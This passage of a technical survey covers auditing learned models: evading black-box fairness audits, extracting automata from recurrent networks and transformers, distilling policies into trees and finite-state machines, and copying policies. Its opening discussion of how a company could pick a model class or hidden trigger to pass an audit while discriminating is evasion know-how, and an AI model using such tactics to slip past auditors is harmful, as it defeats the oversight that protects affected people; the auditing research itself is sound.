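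Real model classes don't contain every function, but large ones can often fit arbitrary answers on a limited set of inputs and still follow a chosen pattern elsewhere. Godinot and colleagues conclude that random sampling is the best strategy for these classes too. Choosing inputs more carefully may still help, but only slightly if the models can follow the pattern closely. For example, suppose the two groups are equally large, the auditor queries 10% of each, and the models can follow any grouping of the remaining inputs with 5% error. The diameter is then at least 1.62, so a better choice of inputs could improve on random sampling by at most 0.18.

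They tested linear models, perceptrons (a type of neural network), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees (which combine many small trees) on three tabular datasets of 395 students, 6,172 criminal defendants and 22,268 adults. The audits covered 10% of each dataset. Across 500 combinations of settings, the diameter grew with a class's *capacity*, measured by how well it can fit random labels. The diameter came close to 2 on the student and adult datasets, but the effect was weaker for the defendants.

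The most accurate settings were mostly easy to audit, with diameters near zero on the two larger datasets. A company that wanted only the best predictions would therefore tend to choose an auditable class. To evade the audit, it could instead choose the class with the largest diameter, which reduced accuracy by less than 1% except for trees and linear models on the small student dataset.

The 1% figure compares the most accurate model in each of the two classes, so it measures the accuracy lost by having room to manipulate the result. Using that room could reduce accuracy further. Godinot and colleagues did not train a model that passes the audit and then discriminates, and a model that exploited the full diameter would decide almost entirely by group membership, which would usually make it inaccurate. For linear models on the larger datasets, the small loss means little, because even the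 settings most open to manipulation left hardly any room for it. The result is more worrying for gradient-boosted trees, which combined high capacity with a small loss of accuracy.

Godinot and colleagues argue that regulators need either more than black-box access or certificates that the company has to produce. A modest form of extra access would be to require the company to commit to its weights before the audit, for example by depositing a copy. With the model fixed, about 3,500 random queries in each group are enough to estimate μ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the model's capacity, because μ is an average over many inputs. A commitment does not help detect a combination lock, because the secret is already in the weights when the company deposits them, and one sequence in 3.5 billion has almost no effect on an average.

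## Experiments with a known answer: automata extracted from recurrent networks and transformers

When a surrogate contains a strange rule, an auditor often can't tell whether the policy follows that rule or the extraction went wrong. Researchers can separate the two by choosing a small automaton for a network to learn. They use it to label strings as accepted or rejected, train the network on the labels and then extract an automaton from the network. Training was imperfect if the network labels any string differently from the original automaton, and extraction was imperfect if the extracted automaton labels any string differently from the network.

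The set of strings that the network should accept is a *formal language*, and the language is *regular* if a finite automaton can recognise it. Many of the experiments use the seven Tomita grammars, regular languages over the symbols 0 and 1 that date from 1982. The first consists of all strings of ones, and the fourth of all strings without three zeros in a row. Each can be recognised by an automaton with at most five states. A network that accepts or rejects strings is a policy with two actions. It is a very simple policy because its actions do not affect what it reads next.

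### Comparing the hypothesis with the network's hidden states

Weiss and colleagues used a trained recurrent network as the teacher for L* and replaced the equivalence query with a search through the network's hidden states (its memory vectors). The search maintains two finite models of the network. One is the hypothesis from L*. The other divides the space of memory vectors into regions, initially just one, and treats each region as a state. To find the transitions between these states, the search starts at the network's initial vector, feeds in each possible symbol and records which region the new vector falls in. It repeats this from the first vector it finds in each region, but does not continue from later vectors in that region.

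The search follows the same strings through both models. L* always proposes the smallest machine consistent with its data, so if the two models are equivalent, each region corresponds to exactly one state of the hypothesis. Two kinds of conflict can show that they are not:

- In a *classification conflict*, the network accepts a string that the hypothesis rejects, or the reverse. L* receives the string as a counterexample.
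- In a *partitioning conflict*, two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis. Some continuation must separate those two states, so the search runs the network on both strings followed by that continuation. If the network contradicts the hypothesis on either one, L* receives a counterexample. Otherwise the hypothesis was right to distinguish the two strings, and the region is too coarse.

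Weiss and colleagues refine a region by training a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary with the widest possible margin, to separate the new vector from those that reached the region earlier. Each split adds only one region. They then restart the search, and accept the hypothesis once a search finishes without a conflict.

Earlier methods fixed the regions of the network's state space in advance. Even halving each of 50 dimensions gives 2⁵⁰ regions. When Weiss and colleagues tried this approach in an extended version of their study (2022), some surrogates had about 100,000 states after 500 seconds and still lacked transitions for most long strings.

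Every counterexample from the search is genuine, because the search checks it against the network. But the two models can agree and both be wrong. Suppose a recurrent network controls the refund agent that pays an unverified user's third request. L* first proposes two states, unverified and verified. The empty sequence and v lead to the same region but to different states, so the search splits the region. If the vector after one refused request falls in the same region as the initial vector, the search stops extending that sequence, so it never tries a third request and accepts the wrong hypothesis.

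To make this less likely, Weiss and colleagues make the first split of the space along ten dimensions, and also test each hypothesis on a few known strings or 100 random ones. The extended study includes 180 networks trained on random machines with five or ten states. Without the two precautions, the search accepted most of the first hypotheses. The resulting surrogates averaged about two states in nearly every setting, and they agreed with their networks on only 54% to 75% of the test strings.

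### Errors behind a perfect test score

With these precautions, the method worked well on well-trained networks. Weiss and colleagues recovered the intended machine for all seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds each. They also trained nine networks on random 10-state machines over three letters. The surrogates agreed with these networks on at least 99.8% of strings on average, even at length 1,000. Most of the surrogates had 10 or 11 states, though one had 155. In a larger set of 54 experiments, 36 produced exactly the intended machine. One produced a two-state machine for a five-state target, and it matched its network poorly.

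Balanced parentheses are harder. The alphabet contains the 26 letters and two parentheses, and a string belongs to the language if every parenthesis is matched. No finite automaton can recognise this language, because it would have to track any number of open parentheses. L* therefore produced a series of machines that were each correct up to some nesting depth, and nearly every counterexample raised that depth by one. In 400 seconds, the search through hidden states reached depth 8 on both networks tested. Random sampling reached depth 2 on one and depth 3 on the other, because random strings over 28 symbols seldom contain nested pairs.

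One of these networks had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, yet the search found an unbalanced string that it accepted.

Another network learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "5x.nem", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues had made the invalid examples by changing up to nine characters of valid addresses, so probably few of them looked like "5x.nem". An auditor who measures fidelity on a test set built the same way could miss the same errors.

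The extraction did not give a usable surrogate of the email network. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a 134-state machine whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The method was useful here for finding faults, but a proof about that machine would not have established anything about the network.

### Searching for violations of one property

An auditor checking only one property may not need an accurate surrogate. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) applied black-box checking to recurrent networks. The user supplies an automaton that accepts all permitted strings, and the method looks for a forbidden string that the network accepts. When a hypothesis satisfies the property, the method uses random sampling instead of an equivalence query.

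They trained 30 networks on random automata with up to 30 states and wrote 138 properties for them. Each property permitted every string the original automaton accepted, plus some others, so the automaton satisfied all its properties and any violation was an error of the network. They compared their method with random sampling alone and with extracting a full surrogate before checking it, with a limit of ten minutes per case.

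| Method | Cases with a violation found (of 138) | Average time (seconds) | Average number of queries | Average length of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 92 | 286,063 | 111 |
| Extract, then check | 30 | 444 | 3,701,916 | 7 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 | 28,318 | 11 |

Extracting a surrogate before checking the property was the worst approach by far. Its surrogates averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for the property-directed method, which also found more than three times as many violations. Most of the effort spent making the surrogate accurate did not help check the property.

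Random sampling found violations in more cases than any other method, so the property-directed method missed violations in at least 13 cases. The property-directed runs averaged 21 seconds, so few of these misses can have been timeouts. In most of them, the method must have reported that the network satisfied the property. This is consistent with its guarantee, which allows violations on up to 0.05% of the sampled strings. Random sampling probably found more because it drew more samples. By the formulas in the paper, it could draw up to 16.6 million strings before it stopped, if time allowed, while the property-directed method needed only about 16,600 to accept its first hypothesis.

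Once the method has found a violation, the surrogate can also be used to find a family of related errors. In one case, the network wrongly accepted abcee, and the string abce formed a loop in the surrogate. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. They automated this test and found such a family for 81 of the 109 violations. An auditor can use a family like this to describe what is wrong with the network, which is difficult to do from a random string of 111 symbols.

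They also trained seven networks on records of real contacts between people in schools, hospitals, workplaces and other settings. The networks had to recognise chains of contacts that happened in the right order, as a tool for contact tracing might. The property being checked ignored time and required only that each pair of neighbours in the chain had met at some point. All three methods found violations in every network. The property-directed method needed surrogates with only two states and took 0.4 seconds on average. Random sampling was about as fast, but its violations averaged 13 people, compared with two for the property-directed method. A violation with two people directly identifies a contact that never took place.

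### Hidden states or better tests

Weiss and colleagues compared their search through hidden states with random sampling, which doesn't use what L* has already learned. Muškardin compared the same search with a stronger form of testing and reached a different conclusion about how much access to a network's internals helps.

He trained a network on each Tomita grammar until it made no errors on the training and validation data. He then ran L* on each network with three substitutes for the equivalence query: Weiss and colleagues' original code, random sampling with the usual statistical bound, and *guided tests*, which use the structure of the current hypothesis. He generated the guided tests mainly with the Random-W method. Each extraction had a time limit of 500 seconds. The table gives the number of states in the final surrogates.

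| Tomita grammar | Search through hidden states | Random sampling | Guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

L* adds states only when the network's answers require them, so Muškardin treats larger surrogates as more accurate. For grammar 3, both the search through hidden states and random sampling stopped at the five-state machine that had generated the training data, but guided tests found strings on which the network's output differs from that machine's. For grammar 7, the search through hidden states stopped at two states, although the intended machine has five.

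In a further experiment on grammar 3, Muškardin counted the tests needed to refute each hypothesis. Guided testing took 1,428 tests to find the first difference between the network and the intended machine, while random sampling took 33,929. After that, guided testing needed at most 124 tests in each round he reports, while random sampling needed more than 20,000 each time until it stopped at 46 states. Guided testing becomes more efficient as the hypothesis grows because each new state is another place to explore from.

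The number of states is an indirect measure, and Muškardin acknowledges that two surrogates of different sizes could each contain behaviour that the other lacks. He therefore also tested finished surrogates directly. On a network trained on balanced parentheses, the search through hidden states stopped after finding two counterexamples, and guided tests found another in under five seconds. The Random-W method needed about 166 tests each to refute a surrogate produced by random sampling and its successors. A test generator that favoured inputs leading to a new state needed at most 14.

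In both studies, plain random sampling was a poor substitute for the equivalence query, but the results differ on how much an auditor gains from hidden states. The search through hidden states produced nine or ten counterexamples on the parentheses networks of Weiss and colleagues but two in Muškardin's experiment, so its success seems to depend on the network or the settings. Weiss and colleagues did not compare it with guided tests, and in Muškardin's comparison guided tests did at least as well on every grammar. The results suggest that an auditor without internal access is at less of a disadvantage than Weiss and colleagues' study implied, though all the networks and alphabets were small. An auditor with access can run both methods, since every counterexample is checked against the network, whichever method produced it.

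### Networks trained on undisclosed tasks

The TAYSIR competition of 2023 was closer to a real audit. Participants had to build simple surrogates for trained recurrent networks and transformers. The organisers gave them the models and some validation data but did not disclose the tasks. The winning entry, which Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) describe in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, used automata learning with guided tests, without accessing the models' internals.

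One track of the competition had 11 networks that accepted or rejected strings. Five matched machines with 8, 9, 5, 5 and 2 states. The 8-state machine made no errors on the hidden test data, but stronger testing produced a machine with 10 states. A sixth network matched an 18-state machine on all but 0.0002% of the hidden test data. Stronger testing then found many counterexamples, and the surrogate grew substantially. Muškardin and colleagues suspect that this network had learned a regular language imperfectly.

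For four other networks, the learner could not complete a finite machine that matched the network's behavior. Three of these runs were stopped after 200 to 1,500 rounds, and the resulting surrogates had error rates of 0.014% or less. For the fourth network, increasing the surrogate's size from 200 to 7,708 states only reduced the error rate from 0.12% to 0.075%.

They found no meaningful structure in the last network. The learner kept adding states, but stopping it at different points gave surrogates that were no more accurate than before.

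In the other track, ten networks returned probabilities. Muškardin and colleagues sorted the outputs into 10 to 200 intervals and learned Moore machines whose states output an interval. The machines had between 55 and 1,412 states. Their mean squared errors were below one in a million, but these errors are hard to interpret without knowing how small the probabilities were.

### Transformers

A recurrent network's memory vector is a natural candidate for a state. A transformer has no such vector, because it can use all the earlier symbols each time it computes an output. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) instead divides the activations just before the output layer into regions, and otherwise follows Weiss and colleagues' method, with a version of L* for Moore machines.

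A concurrent method by Zhang and colleagues first trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extracts an automaton from that network. Adriaensen and Maene object that the automaton's states then correspond to those of the recurrent network rather than the transformer. An auditor would also have to check how faithfully the recurrent network imitates the transformer.

Adriaensen and Maene trained small transformers on seven regular languages, using strings of 32 symbols, and tested them on strings of 100. They ran each experiment three times, and 19 of the 21 extractions returned exactly the intended automaton.

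Two of those 19, both for the language Parity, are misleading. Parity contains the strings with an odd number of ones. A two-state machine recognises it, but transformers are known to have trouble learning it. On average, these transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols, and near the end of the long strings they were right only 46% of the time. Two of the three extractions still returned the correct two-state machine, and the third ran out of time. The extracted machines agreed with the transformers on only about half of the outputs near the end of the long strings.

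The search probably missed the problem because it explores short strings first and stops when it finds no new regions, and the transformers were usually right on short strings. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method returns the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. An auditor needs the converse, that the transformer has learned the language whenever the method returns the correct machine. Parity is a counterexample to the converse.

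Extraction was more informative when the training data were at fault. Adriaensen and Maene also trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language, as developers train language models on text. For the language that contains only strings of ones, the intended machine moves to a permanent rejecting state after any zero. The training strings contained no zeros, so the transformers never learned this state. The surrogates lacked it too, and agreed with the transformers on every test string. Because the intended machine was known, the error could be traced to the transformers rather than to the extraction.

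A common measure of success would have hidden this error. It counts a string as rejected as soon as the network marks one symbol as invalid, and ignores the network's later outputs. A network can therefore get a perfect score without learning that the rejection is permanent.

### Strings outside the assumed language

A finite automaton can only approximate a nested language such as balanced parentheses. Da Silva and Yovine instead learn *tree automata*, which read the nesting of a string as a tree and can represent unlimited depth with a few states.

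The standard version of da Silva and Yovine's learner assumes that the network rejects every unbalanced string, so it missed the ones their transformer accepted. They also built a version that queries the transformer on unbalanced strings. This version learned a tree automaton with 53 states instead of 2. The transformer accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 unbalanced strings the learner tried, with similar numbers having too many closing brackets and too many opening ones. The grammars from the two versions still classified a sample of balanced strings identically.

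Test cases with a known answer show that this growth came from the transformer rather than the new learner. On 15 languages where the assumption holds, both versions of the learner produced automata of the same size, and the targets accepted none of 24,228 unbalanced inputs. Da Silva and Yovine also built a target that accepts balanced strings with or without one extra closing bracket at the front. The new version's automaton grew from 2 states to 12, and every unbalanced string the new version found had too many closing brackets, as expected.

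A single unbalanced string that the transformer accepts refutes the assumption. Finding none is weaker evidence in its favor, because the strings the learner tries depend on its progress. For the same reason, 9,535 out of 12,001 is not an estimate of how often the transformer accepts unbalanced strings in general.

An auditor who sends an agent only well-formed requests makes a similar assumption about malformed ones.

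### When the surrogate keeps growing

If the network is deterministic, a surrogate that keeps growing is evidence about the network and does not mean the learner is malfunctioning. The experiments suggest three explanations for this growth, and an auditor can partly tell them apart by how the surrogate grows.

If the network follows a simple rule that no finite automaton can represent, the hypotheses tend to grow in a regular pattern. For balanced parentheses, each counterexample added one level of nesting. The auditor can read the rule from the sequence of hypotheses and switch to a richer kind of model, such as a tree automaton.

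If the network has learned a finite rule imperfectly, the surrogate may stay small for a long time and then grow suddenly. For Tomita grammar 3, guided testing took 1,428 attempts to refute the five-state machine, and the next hypotheses had 26, 39 and 257 states. An auditor can notice this jump without knowing the intended rule. The last small hypothesis is a plausible guess at what the network was meant to do, and the counterexample that refuted it is probably an error worth investigating.

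In the remaining cases, such as the email network and the TAYSIR network with no visible structure, the surrogate grows but its fidelity does not improve. The auditor then cannot use the surrogate to prove anything about the network, though individual counterexamples can still expose faults.

The auditor has to measure fidelity on fresh strings as the surrogate grows, because size alone does not show whether a surrogate is faithful. Weiss and colleagues trained another network on simple JSON lists, and their surrogate grew to 441 states. It agreed with the network on every string they sampled and reproduced many of the network's mistakes, such as accepting lists with no closing bracket. The surrogate of the email network had only 134 states but was nearly useless.

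More computing time may not help much. In the extended study, Weiss and colleagues took 40 networks that had learned their 10-state targets poorly and raised the time limit in steps from 50 to 1,000 seconds. Accuracy improved only slightly at each step. The equivalence checks took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but with the longest limit, a single revision of the hypothesis took more than five minutes in every extraction. An auditor interested in a particular property would do better to check it on each small hypothesis than to wait for a surrogate that may never be complete. Khmelnitsky and colleagues checked properties this way.

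## Experiments on control policies: decision trees and finite-state controllers

A control policy affects what it observes next, unlike a network that labels strings. Researchers also have no known correct machine to compare the surrogate with, so they measure the surrogate's reward or its fidelity to the network. Alternatively, they prove a property of the surrogate and argue that it also holds for the network.

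### How VIPER extracts a tree

Much of the work on extracting trees builds on VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018. VIPER needs a simulator, a network that answers queries and the network's *Q-function*. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the network from then on. Each round has four steps:

1. Play several runs and record the states visited. The network plays the first round, and the latest tree plays each later one.
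2. Query the network for its action in each of these states, and add the answers to the dataset.
3. Draw a training set from the whole dataset, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight w(s).
4. Fit a new decision tree to this training set.

After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that performs best in validation. The first two steps come from DAgger, and the weight is VIPER's addition:

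w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the value of the network's own choice. The weight is therefore the reward the agent would lose by taking the worst possible action. In cart-pole, either push is harmless while the pole is upright, so the weight is small. When the pole is about to fall, a wrong push ends the run and the weight is large. The tree can then use its limited number of nodes on the states where mistakes are expensive.

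This makes the trees much smaller. On Atari Pong, VIPER ran 80 rounds of ten games each and found a tree with 769 nodes that earns the maximum score of 21. DAgger without weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Bastani and colleagues also prove a better bound on lost reward than DAgger's, but the proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so the bound does not cover VIPER.

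The weight has a drawback for an audit, because it measures how much a mistake lowers the reward the network was trained on. If the refund agent's reward depends only on customer satisfaction, paying an unverified user may not lower it, and VIPER will then give little weight to states where this mistake is possible.

For networks without a Q-function, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. With two actions, a state where the network gives one action a 99% probability has a weight of ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6, while a state with a 60–40 split has a weight of 0.41. The tree is therefore trained to match the network most closely where the network gives one action a high probability, whether or not a mistake there would do much harm.

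### What VIPER's proofs cover

Bastani and colleagues proved four kinds of property, all of them about trees.

| Property | Policy checked | Model of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to five Atari Pong states don't change the action | 769-node tree | None needed |
| The player never loses toy Pong | 31-node tree, after a repair to the tree or the game | The toy game's exact equations |
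| The cart-pole stays up for ten steps | Small tree | Linear approximation |
| The cart-pole settles upright | 3-node tree copied from a classical controller | Polynomial approximation |

The Atari Pong result has the weakest connection to a network. The tree takes seven numbers as input, but the network it copies plays from screen images. They trained a separate network on the seven numbers and compared its verification times with the tree's. The tree's action stayed the same when each number shifted by up to 0.5 at the least robust state and 2.8 at the most robust. To transfer this result to a network, an auditor would have to show that the network agrees with the tree at all of the infinitely many points in those ranges.

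The toy Pong proof covers games of any length. The ball starts in the upper half of the screen, and its vertical speed never falls below a set minimum. The solver proves that under the tree's control, the ball always returns to the upper half within 40 steps, where the same argument applies again. Before the tree was repaired, it had played perfectly in test games, but the solver still found a starting position from which it loses. Adding a node to the tree fixes the problem. Lengthening the paddle also fixes it, but changes the game rather than the tree.

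The safety proof for cart-pole covers ten steps, while the test runs lasted 200. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove that the system is stable, meaning that the pole settles upright after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it has this property, because a policy can earn the full reward without it. They therefore extracted another tree from a controller that engineers compute from the equations of motion, and proved that this tree is stable. This is the strongest of the cart-pole results, but it concerns a tree that was not extracted from a neural network.

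### Reward and fidelity can move apart

In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) measured reward and fidelity on the battle game StarCraft II and found that the two diverged, as they did on LunarLander. They extracted trees from networks that control three or eight soldiers against an equal number of enemies. Their own method guides extraction with a reward that includes a penalty for disagreeing with the network.

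| Method | Wins, 3 against 3 | Fidelity, 3 against 3 | Wins, 8 against 8 | Fidelity, 8 against 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 77.2% | 71.7% | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| VIPER | 77.8% | 66.0% | 0.7% | 76.5% |
| Fidelity penalty | 87.7% | 89.3% | 24.0% | 79.1% |

VIPER's trees won 78% of the small battles, although they agreed with the network on only 66% of states. In the large battles they agreed with it more often but almost never won. DAgger's trees had nearly the same agreement there but won about 30 times as often. The penalty helped a lot in the small battles, but in the large ones the tree still disagreed with the network on a fifth of its decisions.

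Most studies report only reward. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) turned publicly available networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear rules and very small networks. They rewrote these policies as plain Python programs that perform one operation at a time, to make running times and program sizes comparable. In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, a linear program computes three weighted sums of position and velocity and takes the action with the largest sum.

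The best balance of simplicity and reward came from a small network on LunarLander and from a tree on Pong, so no type of program was best on every task. On the Atari game Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers, no program scored high enough to count as solving the game. An auditor may therefore find no simple surrogate that plays a complicated game well, let alone one that plays it as the audited network does.

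Kohler and colleagues also timed formal verification. Each query tested whether any state in a given region leads to a given set of actions, for example whether a spacecraft close to the ground ever thrusts downwards. They generated 500 random queries per environment and timed those for which the solver proved that no such state exists. Verification time fell exponentially as the policies became simpler.

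However, they timed verification only for the small neural networks, because trees need a different solver and times from two solvers are, in their view, not comparable. They object to VIPER's comparison of trees with networks for the same reason. The objection matters if verification time is meant to measure how interpretable a policy is, as in their study. But an auditor who just needs an answer can use the best solver for each type of policy, so comparing three seconds with an hour is still useful.

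### Verifying a team of drones

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, report fidelity as well as verified properties. In their simulation, five drones, each controlled by a neural policy, move on a 20 × 20 grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 decisions and fitted a decision tree for each drone, with about 1,800 internal nodes at a maximum depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a maximum depth of 20.

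The smaller trees chose the same action as the network in 97.9% of 20,000 new cases, and the larger ones in 98.3%. Their inputs included features that Farooq and Iqbal designed by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range. With only the drone's raw observations as input, fidelity was 78.2%.

They then translated the trees into Markov chains, models that move between states with fixed probabilities, and ran a model checker on them. This introduced two more approximations. A leaf of a tree can contain states in which the network acts differently, so the chain takes the leaf's action with some probability, 94% on average, and a random action otherwise. A joint model of all the drones would have been too large, so the checker examined collisions one pair at a time and used statistics from 1,000 recorded runs to approximate how the other drones behave.

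The model satisfied 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. Its estimated collision probability was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. Farooq and Iqbal ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes to check whether the results apply to them.

| Event | Model built from trees | Networks in simulation | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.09 |
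| Drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.26 |
| Drones keep a safe distance throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.29 |
| Team captures at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.25 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 0.68 |
| Team captures all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | 0.98 |

The safety estimates are close, but every difference in the table exceeds its 95% margin, so Farooq and Iqbal are wrong to describe the differences as within the margins. The model and the networks do behave differently. The model underestimated safety in all six cases, which is the safer direction for an error, but the method does not guarantee this.

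The theoretical guarantee bounds the collision probability by adding a 2.1% chance of disagreement at each of 200 steps to the model's 0.3%. The resulting upper bound is 420%, which Farooq and Iqbal call vacuous. They also argue that, for seven drones, errors in the pairwise estimates could add at most 1.68 percentage points and would leave the total below 1%. But their estimate before adding these errors is 0.41%, so the total could reach 2.09%.

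The evidence that the networks rarely collide therefore comes from the simulations, which didn't need a tree. The auditor can check the model for other properties and starting positions, but would need to test each new result on the networks.

### How a tree with 98% fidelity can miss every unsafe action

Suppose an auditor compares a network with a tree on 10,000 recorded states. The network acts unsafely in 150 of them. The tree acts safely in all 150 and differs from the network in 50 other states, where both actions are harmless.

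| | Tree takes the same action | Tree takes a different action |
|---|---|---|
| Network acts safely (9,850 states) | 9,800 | 50 |
| Network acts unsafely (150 states) | 0 | 150 |

The tree's fidelity is 9,800/10,000, or 98%. A model checker would correctly report that the tree never acts unsafely in these states. Yet the network acts unsafely three times on average in a run of 200 steps. More generally, a tree with fidelity f can miss every unsafe action if these make up at most 1 − f of the network's actions.

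The way trees learn makes this more likely. Each leaf assigns one action to every state that reaches it, normally the most common action in its training data. If 100 states reach a leaf and the network acts unsafely in 20 of them, the tree will act safely in all 100 unless another test separates the 20. Limiting the tree's size leaves fewer tests for such distinctions.

The drone study shows why an auditor should measure fidelity separately in dangerous states. Of the disagreements between the tree and the network, 7% occurred within two cells of another drone, so these close-range disagreements made up about 0.15% of all states. If drones are that close in 5% of states, the tree agrees with the network in 97% of these dangerous states, but if they are that close in only 0.2% of states, it agrees in about a quarter of them. The overall fidelity would be 97.9% in both cases.

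Counting violations in the recordings would reveal these 150 cases only if the auditor could recognise each one. If a push makes the pole fall ten steps later, the auditor cannot tell from the recorded state alone that the push was unsafe, and has to compare how whole runs end.

### Pruning removes rare behaviour

Trees with thousands of nodes are too large for a person to read. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and prunes them. Its most successful method runs the tree, counts the visits to each node and removes the least-visited nodes in batches. After each batch, it measures the reward again. If the reward has fallen too far, it restores the batch and tries removing each half separately to find the nodes that matter.

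On a version of LunarLander with continuous thrust, the full tree earned 90% of the network's reward and a tree with 32 leaves earned 78%. Ringer and Tokic judge their trees by reward and number of leaves, not by agreement with the network. For an audit, their method removes the wrong nodes. If the refund agent makes a forbidden payment in one session in a thousand, the branch for that payment will be among the first considered for removal. The reward check protects the branch only if removing it lowers the reward enough.

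An auditor could instead use these visit counts to read the least-visited branches first. Some of these branches will be artifacts of the fitting, but the auditor can check each one by querying the network on states that reach it.

### Turning a recurrent policy into a Moore machine

For policies that rely on memory, researchers look for a finite-state controller, which is a finite-state machine that chooses actions. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent paper on these controllers.

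Koul and colleagues built their machines for Atari games by altering the network itself. They added a *quantised bottleneck*, a small network that compresses a vector into a code, each unit of which is −1, 0 or 1, and then reconstructs the vector from that code. They trained one bottleneck on the policy's memory vectors and another on the features it extracts from the screen, using recorded games with some random actions mixed in.

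Next, they inserted both bottlenecks into the policy, so that its memory and observations passed through the codes at every step. If the altered network played worse, they trained it further to match the original's action probabilities. Finally, they ran it and recorded which codes followed which. Each memory code became a state of a Moore machine, and a standard algorithm merged states to produce the smallest equivalent machine.

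A 64-unit memory code has 3⁶⁴ (about 3 × 10³⁰) possible values, but the altered networks used at most 2,621 codes during play. For each game, the table gives the range over four combinations of code sizes.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
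| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

The method also produced exactly the correct machine, which is known in advance, for six of the seven Tomita grammars, in each case with at least one code size.

In every Atari game, the Moore machine scored exactly the same as the altered network it came from, so the losses on Breakout and Space Invaders came from adding the bottlenecks. Koul and colleagues traced these losses to rare parts of the games that the bottlenecks reconstructed badly. Further training recovered only some of the loss. Before that training, the altered networks scored between 25 and 85 on Breakout.

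Even on the other four games, the machine contains only transitions that occurred in play, so it has no transition for a state and observation that never occurred together.

### Re-reading the machines

*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) found that merging states can hide how a policy works. Before merging, every state in both of the paper's machines for Boxing had a single successor, so observations never affected the next state. After merging, one of these machines had 19 states, and in all 19 the next state depended on the observation. A reader of the merged machine would conclude that the policy reacts to its opponent throughout the game.

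Both descriptions fit because these versions of the games are deterministic, so a deterministic policy plays the same game every time and most screens appear at only one moment. "Move left at step 400" and "move left when this screen appears" then produce the same actions. Koul and colleagues had concluded that their Pong policy reacts to the screen and does not use memory. But one of the two Pong machines in the later study was also a plain sequence before merging, so that policy's recorded play fits a memorised routine just as well. To distinguish the two explanations, an auditor would have to query the network with screens in an order that never occurs in normal play.

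Danesh and colleagues therefore worked with the unmerged machines and looked for *decision points*, states where the next state depends on the observation. Their other Pong machine had a decision point at the start of each rally, where it entered one of three routines. The choice of routine depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and did not affect the score.

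They then removed the branches at each decision point one at a time, starting with the least used, and kept each cut if the score stayed within a set tolerance. For all seven Atari games they studied, this left a fixed sequence of actions that did not depend on the screen and scored at least as well as before. On LunarLander, where chance plays a larger part, 184 of 195 decision points remained in one machine and 230 of 249 in the other.

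These results show that the Atari policies did not need screen input to earn their scores, but not that the networks make no use of it. Danesh and colleagues state that the pruning is not meant to preserve equivalence. A property proved of the pruned machine would apply to one fixed sequence of actions in one deterministic game. In Atari games with randomness, different runs mostly passed through different states, and the machines were hard to analyse. The method may be inadequate for such games, or the networks may store many nearly fixed routines and follow whichever fits best.

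### Copying a policy from its observed actions

Bottlenecks require access to the network's internals. Research on model extraction has tested how closely someone without that access can copy a policy. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020), the copier sees only states and the actions the policy takes in them. The copy is another neural network, so it is no easier to verify, but the experiment gives some idea of how closely a copy learned from observation alone can match the original.

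Chen, Guo and colleagues copied cart-pole policies using a form of imitation learning that trains a second network to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the original's. They then gave both policies the same states, sampled 100 actions from each and compared the action frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For a policy that samples actions from learned probabilities, the divergence was below 0.05 on 97% of states. A new policy trained with the same algorithm, but without imitation, was much less similar to the original.

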